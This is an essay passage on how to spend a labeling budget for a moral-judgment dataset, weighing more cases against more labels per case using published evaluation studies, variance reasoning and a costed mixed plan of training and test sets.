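Five labels per case make each verdict more accurate, but that doesn't make up for having a fifth as many cases. This holds only if wrong labels don't favor one of the models. If one model has the same biases as the raters, single labels will very reliably make it look like the better one.

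Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached a similar conclusion with real ratings. Professional translators marked the errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems (each group included one human translation, counted as a system). Three translators rated each document. The researchers simulated many smaller studies using different subsets of these ratings, and measured how often a repeat of a study would put the systems in the same order wherever the original had found a significant difference. One rating on each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents.

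How Riley and colleagues assigned documents mattered even more. For English–German, having the same translator rate all the systems' versions of a document roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations at random, because a severe translator then marks all the systems down equally. A moral labeling project can do the same by having each rater judge every model's answer to a given case. But they caution that their raters were experts and that the study covered only rankings, not absolute quality. A project measuring whether a model is too harsh can't rely on the raters' severity canceling out.

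Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) gave nearly the opposite advice in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. One of their datasets, DICES, contains 350 conversations with a chatbot, and the same 123 people rated the safety of every one. They simulated a model that answers as people do and a worse one with 30% of its answers changed at random. They then asked how many conversations and raters a test needs to tell the two models apart.

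With raters drawn separately for each conversation, the best design for comparing the models' proportions with the human ones had 40 raters per conversation. With the same raters across all conversations, as in the real dataset, the best number was 100. Both designs used 1,000 ratings in total, so the number of conversations fell from 25 to 10. Since 100 was the largest number tested, the optimum could be higher.

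These figures are for mean absolute error, the average gap between two sets of proportions. For accuracy, which compares only the most common answers, the best number stayed at 40, with 5,000 ratings. On a dataset of possibly toxic comments, one rating per comment was best for accuracy under both ways of drawing raters.

This is partly because a single label cannot show how opinion is divided. Suppose opinion on a case is evenly split and a model predicts 50%. With one label per case, the recorded share is always 0% or 100%, so this correct prediction appears to be off by 50 points. With five labels it appears to be off by 19 points on average, and with twenty by 9.

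The increase from 40 to 100 has another cause. If the same K raters judge all N cases, the variance of an average is

V(rater)/K + V(case)/N + V(residual)/(NK)

and adding cases does nothing to the first term, because the same severe or lenient people judge the new cases too. This is when a warning in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* applies: "adding items does nothing if the problem is rater disagreement". If each new case comes with new raters, adding cases does help. Take variances of 1, 1 and 1.5. Five people who all rate the same 200 cases give a variance of 0.21, while 200 separate groups of five give 0.0075. So the result for DICES is a reason to recruit many people, but they don't all have to rate the same cases.

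*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), earlier work by some of the same researchers, also found that the best balance between cases and labels per case depends on the measure. On every dataset tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. Measures that use the full range of answers gained most from more raters. A moral project should therefore use its labels to cover more cases if it tests for majority verdicts, and to get more raters per case if it tests whether a model can predict how divided people are.

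### The value of a second label

Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, measured how quickly additional labels lose value, using three collections of dialogues in which three people had labelled the emotion in each utterance. They hid one person's label and predicted it from none, one or both of the others. The score was the logarithm of the probability given to the hidden label, so we can convert each improvement into a percentage.

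| Dataset | Increase in probability from the first label | Further increase from the second | Value of the second relative to the first, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 79% | 25% | 38% |
| M3ED | 78% | 20% | 32% |
| EmoWOZ | 20% | 7% | 38% |

A second label thus added about a third as much information as the first. If cases are free, this favors labeling new cases. But if each case costs $1, a new case with its label costs $1.105, while a second label on an existing case costs $0.105, less than a tenth as much for about a third of the information.

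The comparison predicted each opinion from other people's labels, without the text, so the first label's measured value included information that a language model could have worked out by reading the utterance. For such a model, the first label would be worth less, and the gap between the two labels might be smaller. The study also measured how well labels predict another opinion about the same utterance, not how much a model learns from them about other utterances. Moral verdicts may behave differently from emotions, but there is no obvious reason for the second label to be worth as much as the first.

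### Rare situations and contested ones

The moral argument for coverage is that a model may treat people badly in situations its makers never thought to include. Suppose one case in 1,000 involves a family whose religion gives special weight to how a person dies. A random collection of 2,000 cases has a 14% chance of containing no such case. A random collection of 10,000 will almost certainly contain some, and will average ten. Without any examples, the model will probably apply what it learned from cases about more common kinds of families.

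Broad coverage also provides some redundancy. Ten similar cases with one label each give the model ten opinions on much the same question, as two cases with five labels each would, but with more variation among the cases. This works if the model treats the cases as similar and they deserve the same verdict. If the patient had asked the nurse to tell the truth in three of the ten, the model may average the labels together even though that request should change the verdict.

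More cases don't help if the raters misunderstand the people involved. Raters who know nothing about a custom may be wrong about it more often than right, and then more labels per case don't help either. A few labels from people who follow the custom would be more useful than thousands from the usual raters. Adding cases doesn't widen the range of raters, so a dataset with 10,000 cases can still reflect the outlook of one narrow group.

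The argument for more labels per case starts with the disagreement that a single label hides. The nurse who lied and the driver who dented a parked car both get the label "wrong", though a fifth of the population rejects that verdict for the nurse and almost nobody rejects it for the driver. A model that memorizes both labels will call both acts wrong with the same confidence. If it advises thousands of nurses, they will all get a one-sided answer with no hint that reasonable people disagree.

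In principle, a model can learn proportions from single labels, since in a large set of similar cases about 71% would be labelled "wrong" and 29% "not wrong". But checking whether it has learned them requires several labels per case on at least some cases. Repeated labels are therefore hard to do without in testing, while in training a model can partly make up for their absence. Rare situations mainly need more cases in training, and contested ones mainly need more labels per case in testing. A project can therefore meet a good part of both moral demands, so it seems wrong to me to present them as a conflict.

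### A mixed plan

*Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) proposes spreading a labeling budget unevenly, so that some examples get no label, some get one and some get several. For a project with 10,000 labels and cases from an existing collection, an uneven plan could look like this:

| Part | Cases | Labels per case | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad training set | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
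| Second look at doubtful training cases | 480 of the 5,000 | 5 new ones | 2,400 |
| Broad test set | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Deep test set | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |

The 10.5-cent price per label already covers repeated items and excluded raters, so they don't need a separate row. Limiting each rater to about 50 labels would require 200 raters. With that many, a few severe raters would not dominate the results, and 50 labels each would still give some idea of how each person answers.

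The broad training set should include more rare situations than a random sample would. With the mix of cases from the start of this section, about 745 of its 5,000 labels would differ from the majority verdict. To find them, the project trains a model on four fifths of the cases and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. It repeats this with each fifth held out in turn, so that every case gets a prediction from a model that never saw its label. The label-based rule from Sheng and colleagues doesn't help at this stage, because every case has only one label and therefore gets the same score.

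The 480 cases to be relabeled could include 280 that look clear but where the model's confident prediction contradicts the label. If the model is right on 98% of clear cases, about 235 of these labels are wrong, and five new labels per case will correct nearly all of them. Relabeling 280 random cases would correct only about 27 labels. If the model is right on only 90% of clear cases, half of the contradictions are model errors, but the new labels would still correct about 140 mistakes.

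The other 200 should come from subjects known to divide people, such as comforting lies, regardless of what the model predicts. For all 480, the soft label should use only the five new answers. The project picked many of these cases because the first label looked odd, so counting that label again would exaggerate the disagreement. No case should get more than five new answers, even if those answers are divided.

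The broad test set measures how often a model matches a randomly chosen person's verdict, to within about 3 percentage points. It can also compare models, as long as the difference between them isn't too small. The deep test set shows whether a model can predict how divided people are. Half of the 80 cases could come from contested subjects and half from the rare situations, with raters from the groups concerned where possible.

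Ten of the 20 raters on each deep case would answer "Is it wrong?" and the other ten would answer "Is it permissible?" On a single case, the margin of error on the difference between the wordings is about 44 points, too wide to be useful. Across all 80 cases it shrinks to about 5 points, or somewhat more because each person rates several cases, so a 25-point gap like the one in the nurse example would be obvious.

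If the project has to pay $1 for each case, this plan costs $7,130, of which $6,080 goes to the cases. It would then make sense to cut the broad training set and collect more labels for each remaining case. After the first 2,500 training labels, the project can also compare a model trained on all of them with one trained on half before spending the rest of its budget. If the additional cases noticeably raised accuracy on the test sets, more cases are still worth buying. If not, the next labels should go to cases the project already has.
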